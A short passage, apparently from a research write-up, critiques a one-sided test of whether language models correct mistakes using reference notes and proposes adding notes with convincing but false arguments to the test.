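Larger models may separate the two more easily. The test was also one-sided, because the notes always supported the right answer. A model that accepted anything resembling a reference note would have corrected its mistakes just as well, so the test can't show whether a model evaluated the arguments in the notes. A stricter test would include notes with convincing but false arguments, and give credit only to a model that rejected those and accepted the sound ones.
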